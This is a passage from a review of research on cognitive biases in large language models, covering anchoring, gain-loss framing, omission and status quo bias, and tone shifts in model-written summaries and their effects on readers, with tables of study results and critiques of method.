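| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. The table supports this for QwQ, whose utility fell by about 0.26, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, the model it was built from. For o1, it holds only when the prompt warned the buyer. Without the warning, o1 lost 0.40 and GPT-4o lost 0.38. Both reasoning models also got better prices when nobody had mentioned anchoring, so part of their advantage comes from better bargaining.

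The instruction to the seller may also have changed more than the opening offer. In one negotiation over an apartment, a seller without the instruction opened at $2,550 and agreed to $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and agreed to $2,450. The opening offer rose by $200 and the final price by $300, which suggests that the seller also conceded less. An opening offer is also relevant to the negotiation, since the buyer can infer something from it about what the seller will accept. Fixing the seller's later replies and varying only the opening offer would isolate the anchor's effect.

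GPT-4o buyers paid more when the seller opened with a high price, but their average scores on a satisfaction questionnaire were slightly higher. A company that asked its purchasing agent how a negotiation went would therefore get no sign that it had paid more.

### Grading after an earlier score

A number can also reach a model by accident, as when a model grades revised work and the prompt still contains the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), using eight models and 20 fixed answers of moderate to good quality. The models scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the answer and the grading criteria. Others also described the answer as a revision, and a third set added an attempt number and an earlier score, which was drawn at random from 0 to just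 under 4.

Compared with the plain prompt, the prompt that included an earlier score lowered the average grade by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It made almost no difference to the grades from Llama-3.3-70B and no clear difference to those from Llama-3.1-8B. The share of answers that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

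GPT-4.1's results suggest that the effect of an earlier score isn't always anchoring in the usual sense. On one piece of creative writing, its average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision and 4.36 when the prompt gave an earlier score. The average was almost the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the anchoring index would be about zero, even though including an earlier score clearly went with a lower grade. GPT-4.1 may have been responding to the information that the text had failed before. On a summary, by contrast, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27.

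Kapetanovic and colleagues chose the earlier scores at random but did not tell the models this, so a model could reasonably have treated a low score as another grader's opinion. Using that score to set the second grade is still a problem if the second grade is supposed to be an independent check, because the first grader's mistakes then count twice.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, borderline or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it did. For the other 219 messages, the researchers inserted a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Every label shown in these tests was wrong, so the tests measure the harm from wrong labels but not the benefit of correct ones.

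### Remedies in the prompt

Huang and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt on two small models. The table gives the average anchoring index in the standard test.

| Addition to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Request to think carefully | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Background information | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Second turn to improve the answer | 0.37 | 0.56 |
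| Request to set a standard first, then answer | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Only the last addition helped both models more than slightly. But on the slot machine questions, it raised the share with clear anchoring from 29% to 33% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen.

Jhang asked models for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. This reduced Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20, so a developer would have to test this method on the model they use. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but the average drop was only 0.015, from a typical score of about 0.16, and could be due to chance.

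Warnings have had mixed results. In the negotiations, telling the buyer about the seller's tactic recovered about a sixth of the loss for GPT-4o, half for Qwen2.5 and o1, and all of it for QwQ. Kapetanovic and colleagues compared a warning to disregard earlier scores with an instruction to assess each criterion step by step. The first two columns below show results for GPT-4.1 grading a single summary, and the last column shows results for the 219 messages with a wrong label inserted.

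| Prompt | Change in grade when an earlier score is shown | Change in grade per point of earlier score | Change in accuracy when a wrong label is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | 0.27 | −7.8 points |
| Step by step | −0.63 | 0.51 | −5.5 points |
| Warning | −0.46 | −0.01 | 0.0 points |

The middle column is equivalent to an anchoring index, and by that measure the warning eliminated anchoring. But including any earlier score in the prompt still lowered the grade as much as it did without the warning. Comparing only high and low anchors would miss this drop. On the messages, the warning protected accuracy, but step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 68.0% even without an earlier label.

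Hiding the earlier score or label is more dependable than a warning, and it only requires leaving out a line of the prompt. GPT-4.1 classified 76.3% of the 219 messages correctly with the standard prompt and no label, slightly more than the 74.4% with the warning. A buying agent has to see the seller's opening offer, but a developer could have it set a maximum price in a separate call before the negotiation starts. Takenami and colleagues gave their buyers a target but no maximum, so it is still untested whether a maximum would make a high opening offer less effective.

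## How wording and defaults change a model's choices

A framing effect occurs when a change of wording changes a choice. The standard example is the disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. An outbreak threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader chooses between a programme with a guaranteed result and a gamble. Some readers read a version that describes the results as lives saved, and others read one that describes them as deaths.

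| Version | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that no one is |
| Loss | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |

Both rows describe the same programmes. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, and the gamble also saves 200 on average:

(1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200.

People typically choose the certain programme in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version, according to *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty*. Someone can reasonably prefer either programme but should prefer the same one in both versions.

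According to prospect theory, the switch occurs because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. For example, if people valued an outcome at the square root of the number of lives, saving 200 people would be worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 would be worth 24.5 ÷ 3, or 8.2, so they would choose the certain programme. By the same rule, the certain deaths of 400 people would count as a loss of 20.0 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as a loss of 16.3, so they would choose the gamble.

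Describing an operation as having "90% survival" or "10% mortality" is a different kind of framing, because both phrases describe the same fact and no gamble is involved. Psychologists call this attribute framing. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, trace the distinction to a 1998 paper by Levin and colleagues. Malberg and colleagues' framing items also use attribute framing, so their high average score for framing is weak evidence of how models handle gambles. Knipper and colleagues' question about two surgeons is different again, because a model can get it wrong just by failing to convert a mortality rate into a survival rate.

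### Gain and loss wording in six models

Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four scenarios with the same structure as the disease problem, involving 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 pieces of equipment in a storm and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. Each scenario has a gain version and a loss version. For the fund and the forest, the prompt gives the gamble's chance of success only as a range, from 10% to 50%, so it is unclear which option is better. This uncertainty doesn't affect the test because the range is the same in both versions.

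In some runs, the models could first pick up to two, three or four of seven information cards to read, on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how often each model chose the certain option in runs without cards, and the gap between the two wordings in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, two cards | Gap, four cards |
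|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models were biased in the same direction as people, and the effects were large. The gaps between wordings were mostly smaller with cards, but this is weak evidence that reading more makes a model less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. With cards, every model already chose the certain option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so a further push toward that option could only narrow the gap. The prompts with cards also used an extra turn, which may itself have affected the models' choices.

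Whether a framing effect shrinks also depends on the scale used to measure it. In a regression on all versions of the scenarios, loss wording cut Gemini's odds of choosing the certain option to about an eighth, both without cards and with four. Measured in odds, its framing effect did not shrink, although the gap in the table fell from 27 points to 7. In GPT-4o mini, the gap nearly doubled between two cards and four.

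For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from one prompt, in which 400 people in the outbreak "will die for certain". Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps with cards were 3 points or less. The prompt closely resembles the original disease problem, so the models may have repeated a familiar answer. They may also have reacted to the mention of deaths, which no other scenario contains.

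Chandramouli and Gernand also tested two paraphrases of each original scenario that kept the same numbers and gain or loss wording. Across these versions, the gap without cards varied by 7 points in the steadiest model and 50 in the least steady. A single figure for how strongly a model responds to framing is therefore of little use unless it averages over several wordings.

The study included 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When they opened at most one, they chose the certain option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. That gap is smaller than any model's gap without cards, but the comparison is rough because the students always saw the outbreak and the fund first, as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, as losses. The difference may therefore partly reflect the topics or their order. Students who opened more cards showed no clear gap,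 but they chose how much to read.

### Models that reason first

None of those six models reasoned before answering, since Chandramouli and Gernand turned off Gemini's thinking step. Reasoning seems to make a big difference. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on risky choices and ran a matched experiment with people. The conversational models' choices changed with gain and loss wording, the order of the options, and whether the prompt described the odds or listed past outcomes. The reasoning models were insensitive to wording and order, and came closer to maximising the expected payoff.

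Ge and colleagues compare pairs of open models and identify training in mathematical reasoning as a key difference between the two types. This is plausible, because a model that calculates how many people survive under each programme gets the same numbers from either version.

The protection from reasoning may depend on the prompt. The model in Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120B, also reasons before it answers, but it showed a strong framing effect when the prompt named the experiment. Perhaps it recalled the famous result instead of working out the numbers.

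### When two wordings carry different information

"200 people will be saved" doesn't strictly specify what happens to the other 400. A reader might take it to mean at least 200, which would make the certain programme better than the gamble on average. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the certain programme is worse on average. Anyone who reads the two versions this way is right to switch programmes and isn't showing bias. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that their two outbreak versions may not be exact complements.

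A speaker's choice of words can also hint at what they recommend. A surgeon who mentions the 90% survival rate may be encouraging the patient to go ahead, while one who mentions the 10% mortality rate may be urging caution. A model that has learned how people talk could pick up on such hints.

Researchers can partly answer the objection by making every outcome exact. In Bini and colleagues' pair of money questions, the certain option is a gain or loss of exactly $500, so it can't be read as "at least $500". Three of the four large models still switched every time, though they may have memorized these well-known questions.

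Another way to reduce the effect of framing is to state the probability both as a gain and as a loss in the prompt. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice in high-stakes situations and stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The recommendation changed category in about a third of the matched sets of prompts. Most of these changes were into or out of "uncertain", and direct reversals from yes to no were rare. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the two versions disagreed about as often as repeated runs of a single version did.

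Including both probabilities in both prompts is a useful remedy, but it doesn't show why the wording mattered. It leaves little difference for a model to respond to, whether the model had failed to work out the missing number or had treated the choice of words as a hint. The cause may not matter much to the person asking. A patient who types "10% of people die" because a leaflet put it that way isn't hinting at anything and would not expect the phrasing to change the advice.

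In *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search*, Cohen, Littor and colleagues (2026) added a number that the models could have calculated themselves. In invented emergencies, eight models compared a 60% chance of saving 40 people with a 40% chance of saving N people. Each model divided seven priority points between the two options, and the researchers raised or lowered N until they found the value at which the model began to favour the riskier rescue. At N = 60, both options save an expected 24 people (0.6 × 40 and 0.4 × 60).

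Six of the models had median tipping points between 58 and 62, whether or not the prompt stated the expected number of lives saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 74 without that statement and 66 with it. This means it favoured the riskier rescue only when that option was expected to save at least 5.6 more lives without the statement, or 2.4 more with it. Caution alone would not be an error, but this caution depended on whether the prompt stated a number the model could have calculated. Claude Haiku 4.5's tipping point fell further, from 80 to 62, though the uncertainty range for that shift included no change. This experiment doesn't compare gains with losses, but it shows that some recent models respond differently to equivalent prompts even when the extra words add no information.

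### Doing nothing and saying no

The wording of a question about whether to act can also influence the answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to decide or advise in realistic moral dilemmas. In their first study, they compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, as in deciding whether to save water during a drought, the models were more altruistic than people. When weighing costs and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did.

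Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so respect for moral rules alone doesn't seem to explain the preference.

In a second study, most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. An earlier version of the paper by Cheung and colleagues names GPT-4o as the exception. For example, someone who learns that a friend's fiancé has hidden large debts might ask "Should I tell her?" or "Should I keep it from her?" Both questions offer the same two choices, so a model that answers "no" to both gives opposite advice depending on the wording.

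Asking both questions separates the two tendencies. If a model answers "no" to "Should I tell her?" in 80% of runs and to "Should I keep it from her?" in 60%, it recommends silence in 80% of runs with the first wording and 40% with the second. Those shares should match whatever the right advice is, so the difference is an inconsistency. On average, the model recommends silence in 60% of runs, a much weaker lean toward inaction than the 80% a researcher would find by asking only the first question.

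No such standard exists for the preference for inaction. A person who thinks it wrong to interfere in other people's engagements may be mistaken, but they aren't contradicting themselves. Cheung and colleagues show that models favour inaction more than people do, which matters if many people ask the same few models for advice. They also compared models with and without the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that both biases probably come from that tuning.

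The way a prompt presents the options can distort the results of moral tests even when the wording of the dilemma stays the same. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models changed their answers when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". These labels carry no information about right and wrong, so hidden meaning can't explain the change. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments can't be upheld because the presentation of the options biased them.

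### Existing policies and new ones

Doing nothing usually keeps things as they are, so omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias, the preference for an option because it is the existing one. The two biases lead to different choices when a law will expire unless parliament renews it, because keeping the law then requires action. Huang and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Ritov and Baron that distinguished the two experimentally. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) describes the classic evidence for status quo bias in people, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser found in 486 students' choices about budgets, investments and jobs.

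In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested six chatbots for the same bias. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the design. The researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas by combining four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. In one, a political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The researchers posed each dilemma at every percentage from 1% to 100%, once with the plan as a new proposal and once with it already in place. Another model sorted the 28,800 answers into proceed, backtrack or unclear.

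The chatbots supported the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of support were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The two percentages by themselves imply a ratio of about 4.5:

(0.70 ÷ 0.30) ÷ (0.34 ÷ 0.66) ≈ 4.5.

The higher figure may come from comparing answers within the same dilemma, which can produce a larger ratio than comparing overall averages. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

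A tendency to say "no" could produce this result without any preference for the status quo. In the turbine example, "no" preserves the status quo whether the staffer asks about introducing the pause or repealing it. If all the questions took this form, a chatbot that answered "no" about two thirds of the time would produce figures close to 34% and 70%. However, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the models answered "yes" to proceeding with 70% of existing plans, which a tendency to say "no" can't explain. Separate results for questions about keeping a policy and questions about repealing it would show how much each tendency contributes.

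The same researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in advice on recipes, 40% of which were vegetarian or vegan, or on home heating, where 21% of the suggestions were heat pumps. One likely reason is that these queries were less controlled than the policy dilemmas, which varied only what was already in place. A request for a dinner recipe may not contain an existing option for the model to favour, and a share such as 40% shows a bias only when compared with a baseline such as what people already cook. The lack of a clear bias in these areas therefore doesn't count against the policy result.

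The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. A model could recommend electric cars less often than people buy them without preferring the status quo itself, if its training text came from years when fewer people drove them. The chatbots were also 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. Such a user probably has somewhere to charge one, so the suggestion may be good advice.

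Malberg and colleagues found the opposite in management decisions, where models from 2024 mostly chose change. They offered the models two options with one marked as the status quo, then repeated the question with the other marked, to separate a preference for the status quo from a preference for a particular option. The two studies used different models, subjects and question formats, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Given that disagreement, the climate study is not evidence that models generally prefer existing arrangements.

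An existing policy also differs from a proposal in ways that a sensible adviser would consider. Somebody has already approved it, people have planned around it, and repealing it takes effort. People judging policies can likewise have good reason to treat the two differently. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large national sample gave lower ratings to a town layout designed for walking and cycling when it was described as planned than when it was described as already in place. Respondents told it was in place could reasonably infer that the town had made it work.

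Researchers could use the range of drawbacks in the chatbot study to measure how much weight the models give to a plan already being in place. They could find the point at which each model stops supporting a new plan and the point at which it stops supporting an existing one, much as Cohen and colleagues did with lives saved. If a model rejected a new turbine pause once it reduced the emissions savings by 5% but kept an existing pause until the reduction reached 7%, the trouble of repealing the pause might justify the difference. It would be much harder to justify keeping the existing pause until the reduction reached 60%.

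## Slant in model-written summaries and its effect on readers

Many people ask a model to shorten a text that they don't plan to read themselves. Because a summary leaves out most of the original, it can give a different impression even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a council report contains four facts about a new bus route:

- Passenger numbers rose by 20% in six months.
- Most passengers in a survey liked the new buses.
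- One bus in six ran late.
- The route cost £300,000 more than planned.

A summary can be accurate but slanted because of what it leaves out. For example, a summary of a report on a new bus route might say that passengers like the buses and that their numbers rose by 20%, but omit that the route went £300,000 over budget and that one bus in six ran late. Another might give only the second pair of facts. A summary that includes all four can still lean one way by putting the good news or the bad news first. It can also lean through its tone, since "five buses in six ran on time" gives the same information as "one bus in six ran late" but sounds better.

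The worry about model-written summaries is that models write slanted text, that the text changes what individual readers think or do, and that society becomes more divided as a result. Experiments support the first two claims much better than the third.

### How often summaries change the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise Amazon reviews of electronics and news interviews from CNN and NPR. GPT-4o mini then labelled each original and each summary positive, neutral or negative. Averaged across the models, 26.42% of the summaries had different labels from their originals.

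They also measured primacy bias, here a tendency to give too much weight to the opening of a text. They split each original into three equal parts and scored how similar each part was in meaning to the summary, with 1 for a perfect match. They counted a summary as biased if the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third, and 10.12% of summaries did.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), shows which way the tone moved. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

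| Change from original to summary | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Negative to neutral | 3.9% | 11.2% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Negative to positive | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Positive to negative | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. In both kinds of text, more summaries moved to neutral than away from it.

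A changed label doesn't always mean a distorted summary. In one review, a customer praises a tablet's apps and wallpaper, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by saying they are returning it. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the praise briefly, then lists the faults and the return. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but "negative" seems a fair label for a review by someone returning the product. Some of the 26% must be cases like this one or labelling errors. Scoring human-written summaries of the same texts would show how much of the figure is specific to models.

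The primacy score is harder to trust. Alessa and colleagues tried a remedy in which Llama 3 8B summarised the beginning, middle and end of each review separately, giving each about a third of the total length. This should have reduced any bias toward the opening, but the primacy score rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. The score may be partly due to openings often introducing the subject of the whole text, so that even a balanced summary resembles the opening.

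### Summaries in web browsers

Most of the models in that study were small or already old. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features people now use in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets and used language models and a classifier to compare each summary's tone with its article's.

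| Emotion or tone | Share of articles with it whose summaries had less | Share of articles without it whose summaries added it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Political slant followed the same pattern. Summaries were more neutral than the original for roughly 31% of slanted articles, and stayed neutral for 94.7% of neutral ones. Only 2.5% of the sentences in an average summary contradicted the article, so false statements can't explain much of the change in tone.

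Toning down individual articles can still tilt the news as a whole. The browsers softened 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those that criticised them. For Democrats, the two rates were nearly equal. Among articles that took a side on Republicans, critical ones outnumbered favourable ones by about 5 to 1 before summarising and about 6.6 to 1 afterwards. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may have expressed praise and criticism of Republicans differently, making the praise easier to lose in a summary. Even if so, readers would get the same tilted coverage.

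A softer tone also benefits anyone who deserved the criticism. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan compared AI summaries of hotel reviews with the original reviews and found that the summaries were more positive on average. For low-quality hotels, where travellers most need to see the complaints, the increase was up to twice the average.

### Retelling a story

A text may pass through several models before anyone reads it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, studied this with a laboratory version of the telephone game. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarize a story, then to summarize its own summary, and then to summarize the result. They ran five of these chains in each of five experiments, using stories that psychologists had already tested on people.

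When summarizing stories, ChatGPT mostly kept the same kinds of detail that people had kept. In a story about a flight to Australia, it kept more of the bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, than of the good ones, such as an upgrade to business class, by about 12 percentage points on average. The story also contained ambiguous details, such as a man "taking" an old woman's bag, which could mean helping or stealing, and the summaries mostly gave these a negative meaning. In another story, ChatGPT kept details that fitted a stereotype slightly more often than details that contradicted it, by about 6 percentage points.

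The largest difference, about 52 points, was for threats. A report on running shoes included a warning about sprained ankles, and the summaries kept warnings like this while dropping other statements. But the task was to help a friend buy the shoes, who would probably want to know about the risk of a sprain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield use "bias" to mean only that some content spreads better, without implying that it shouldn't.

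Most of the change happened in the first summary, so these effects do not require a long chain of summaries. But four of the five experiments used only one story each, and all five used one model and one prompt.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains, of 100 steps each, with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, the model had to pass on the important parts of the message. They began with a 195-word news article containing 26 details marked in advance. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but about half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one step.

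Losing hedges makes a text sound more certain, but the model also weakened claims that were too strong. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2. By the end of the chain all were near 4.4, so a reader could no longer tell which versions had been confident. Summaries of research can err more consistently in one direction. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* found that several models, including GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek, overgeneralised more than the people who write research summaries for a medical journal. An example would be turning "the drug reduced pain in these patients" into "the drug reduces pain".

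Emotion faded in the long chains, especially negative emotion with a moral charge. This result and the 2023 finding that bad news survives could both hold, because the studies used different models, prompts and texts, and measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted events, while Ghafouri and Ferrara rated emotional intensity, and a summary can mention a theft without conveying outrage about it. The browser results fit this explanation, since the summaries often removed anger but removed fear much less often, and sometimes added fear. Running the 2023 stories through a current model would test the explanation properly.

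### What slanted summaries do to readers

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries affect shopping decisions. Seventy people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after a summary and 52% after an original review. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

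The experiment doesn't show how a typical summary affects readers, because the researchers picked reviews whose tone had changed drastically in the summary, for example from negative to positive. In the paper's earlier version, only 1.4–2.2% of review summaries, depending on the model, changed the tone from negative to positive. Someone who reads one of those summaries may well make a different purchase, but most people will not read one on most days.

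Political opinions move much less. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of student protests in 1968. The accounts came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. GPT-4o wrote some of its accounts without political instructions and others with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

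In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search pages on four debated health topics to 2,004 people. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary. The table gives the shift in opinion toward each text's slant as Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

| Text | Comparison | Shift in opinion (d) |
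|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o history, no political instruction | Wikipedia | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o history, liberal framing | Wikipedia | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o history, conservative framing | Wikipedia | 0.13 |
| Search summary stressing benefits | No summary | 0.25 |
| Search summary stressing harms | No summary | 0.27 |

The result in the first row matters most for ordinary use, because nobody had asked GPT-4o for a slant. Readers of its standard accounts averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia. The difference of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one point in the liberal direction. Because the two averages fall on either side of 3.5, Shu and colleagues describe the difference as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is. The effect was not detectable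 among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The experiment also can't show which text was closer to the middle, because Wikipedia is a human-written comparison, not a neutral one.

The search experiment used summaries that deliberately took one side, so it measures how readers respond to slant, not how much slant search engines add. Only the summaries about harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Those summaries also shifted attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle (d = 0.17). Xu and colleagues had predicted this as an anchoring effect, but people may just be more likely to read whatever is at the top.

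Small changes in wording may not affect readers. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) replaced emotive words in partisan news with milder synonyms and found no detectable effect on how conservative readers judged the articles, although language models simulating readers did respond to the change. Studies that use models to rate slant therefore call for caution, because a model may respond to a difference in tone that would not affect a human reader.

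### Writing with a slanted assistant

People who write with a model's help may adopt its opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favoring one side. Another 500 people judged that these posts leaned toward the assistant's side, and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards leaned the same way. The effect therefore extended beyond the posts to the writers' stated views, at least soon after writing.

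An assistant can have some influence of this kind without having an obvious political opinion. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that an assistant always has to offer some framings, examples or arguments instead of others.

Two studies that used images give better evidence that a bias can persist after people stop using the tool. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified pictures in a simulated medical diagnosis with advice from a system that consistently made the same mistake, and they later repeated that mistake when working alone. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* had people judge whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased program disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgments became more biased. In both tasks, people were learning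 a skill as they went. An opinion about strikes or social media rests on years of experience, so it may return to where it was within days, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

### Whether a human source would do the same

Slanted text from people also changes minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments in which messages from a model shifted Americans' support for policies such as an assault weapon ban about as much as messages from ordinary people did. Both effects were small, and professional campaigners might have been more persuasive than either the model or ordinary people.

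Readers don't seem to discount a text because a machine wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages moved support for a policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was about one point smaller when a label named an AI as the author instead of a person. That difference could easily be chance, even though nearly everyone believed the label. These messages were arguments for a policy, so a summary that only leans to one side would probably move people less.

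In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they saw it as partisan. A warning about slant may therefore protect readers better than a label that only says "AI". But someone who asks for a plain summary of a strike has little reason to suspect slant.

### Whether society becomes more divided

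If everyone reads text with the same slant, opinions may move without moving apart. The history experiment shows why. GPT-4o's liberal accounts shifted liberal readers by 0.205 points and conservative readers by 0.190, both in the liberal direction. The gap between the two groups would therefore hardly change if both read those accounts. The conservative accounts clearly moved only conservatives, by 0.173 points. If each side read only accounts that matched its own politics, the gap would grow by about

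0.205 + 0.173 ≈ 0.38

points on the five-point scale, at least immediately after reading. Division therefore depends on who reads which text as well as on how slanted the text is.

Some results point toward less division. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that people moved toward a partisan model's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. The browsers that Xia and colleagues tested removed anger and partisan slant far more often than they added them. Hu and colleagues did find warmer language about "us" than about "them" in real conversations, but did not test whether it sets people against each other.

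None of these studies measures whether a society becomes more divided as more of its members read model-written text. To measure this, researchers would have to spend months following groups with different access to the same tools, and track which models they chose and what else they read.

A loss of variety seems at least as likely as a rise in division. Ghafouri and Ferrara put a balanced text on data privacy through their chains, and on average fewer than one of its three viewpoints remained. All the original texts acknowledged that every option has drawbacks, but only 59% of the final ones did. People who read only the final versions might disagree less because they would not know about the viewpoints and drawbacks that had been left out.

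## How training data and later tuning shape the biases

Comparing two finished models rarely shows where a bias came from, because they usually differ in size, design, training text and tuning. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of the training, keep the rest the same and measure the bias again. Few can afford to do this with a large model, so most experiments use small models or change only the last stages of training.

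### More training on partisan tweets

Hu and colleagues could not afford to train new models from scratch, so they further trained existing models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by US Republicans or Democrats. The models trained on the tweets once, learning to predict the next token as in pretraining, the first stage that produces a base model. They then completed "We are" and "They are" as before.

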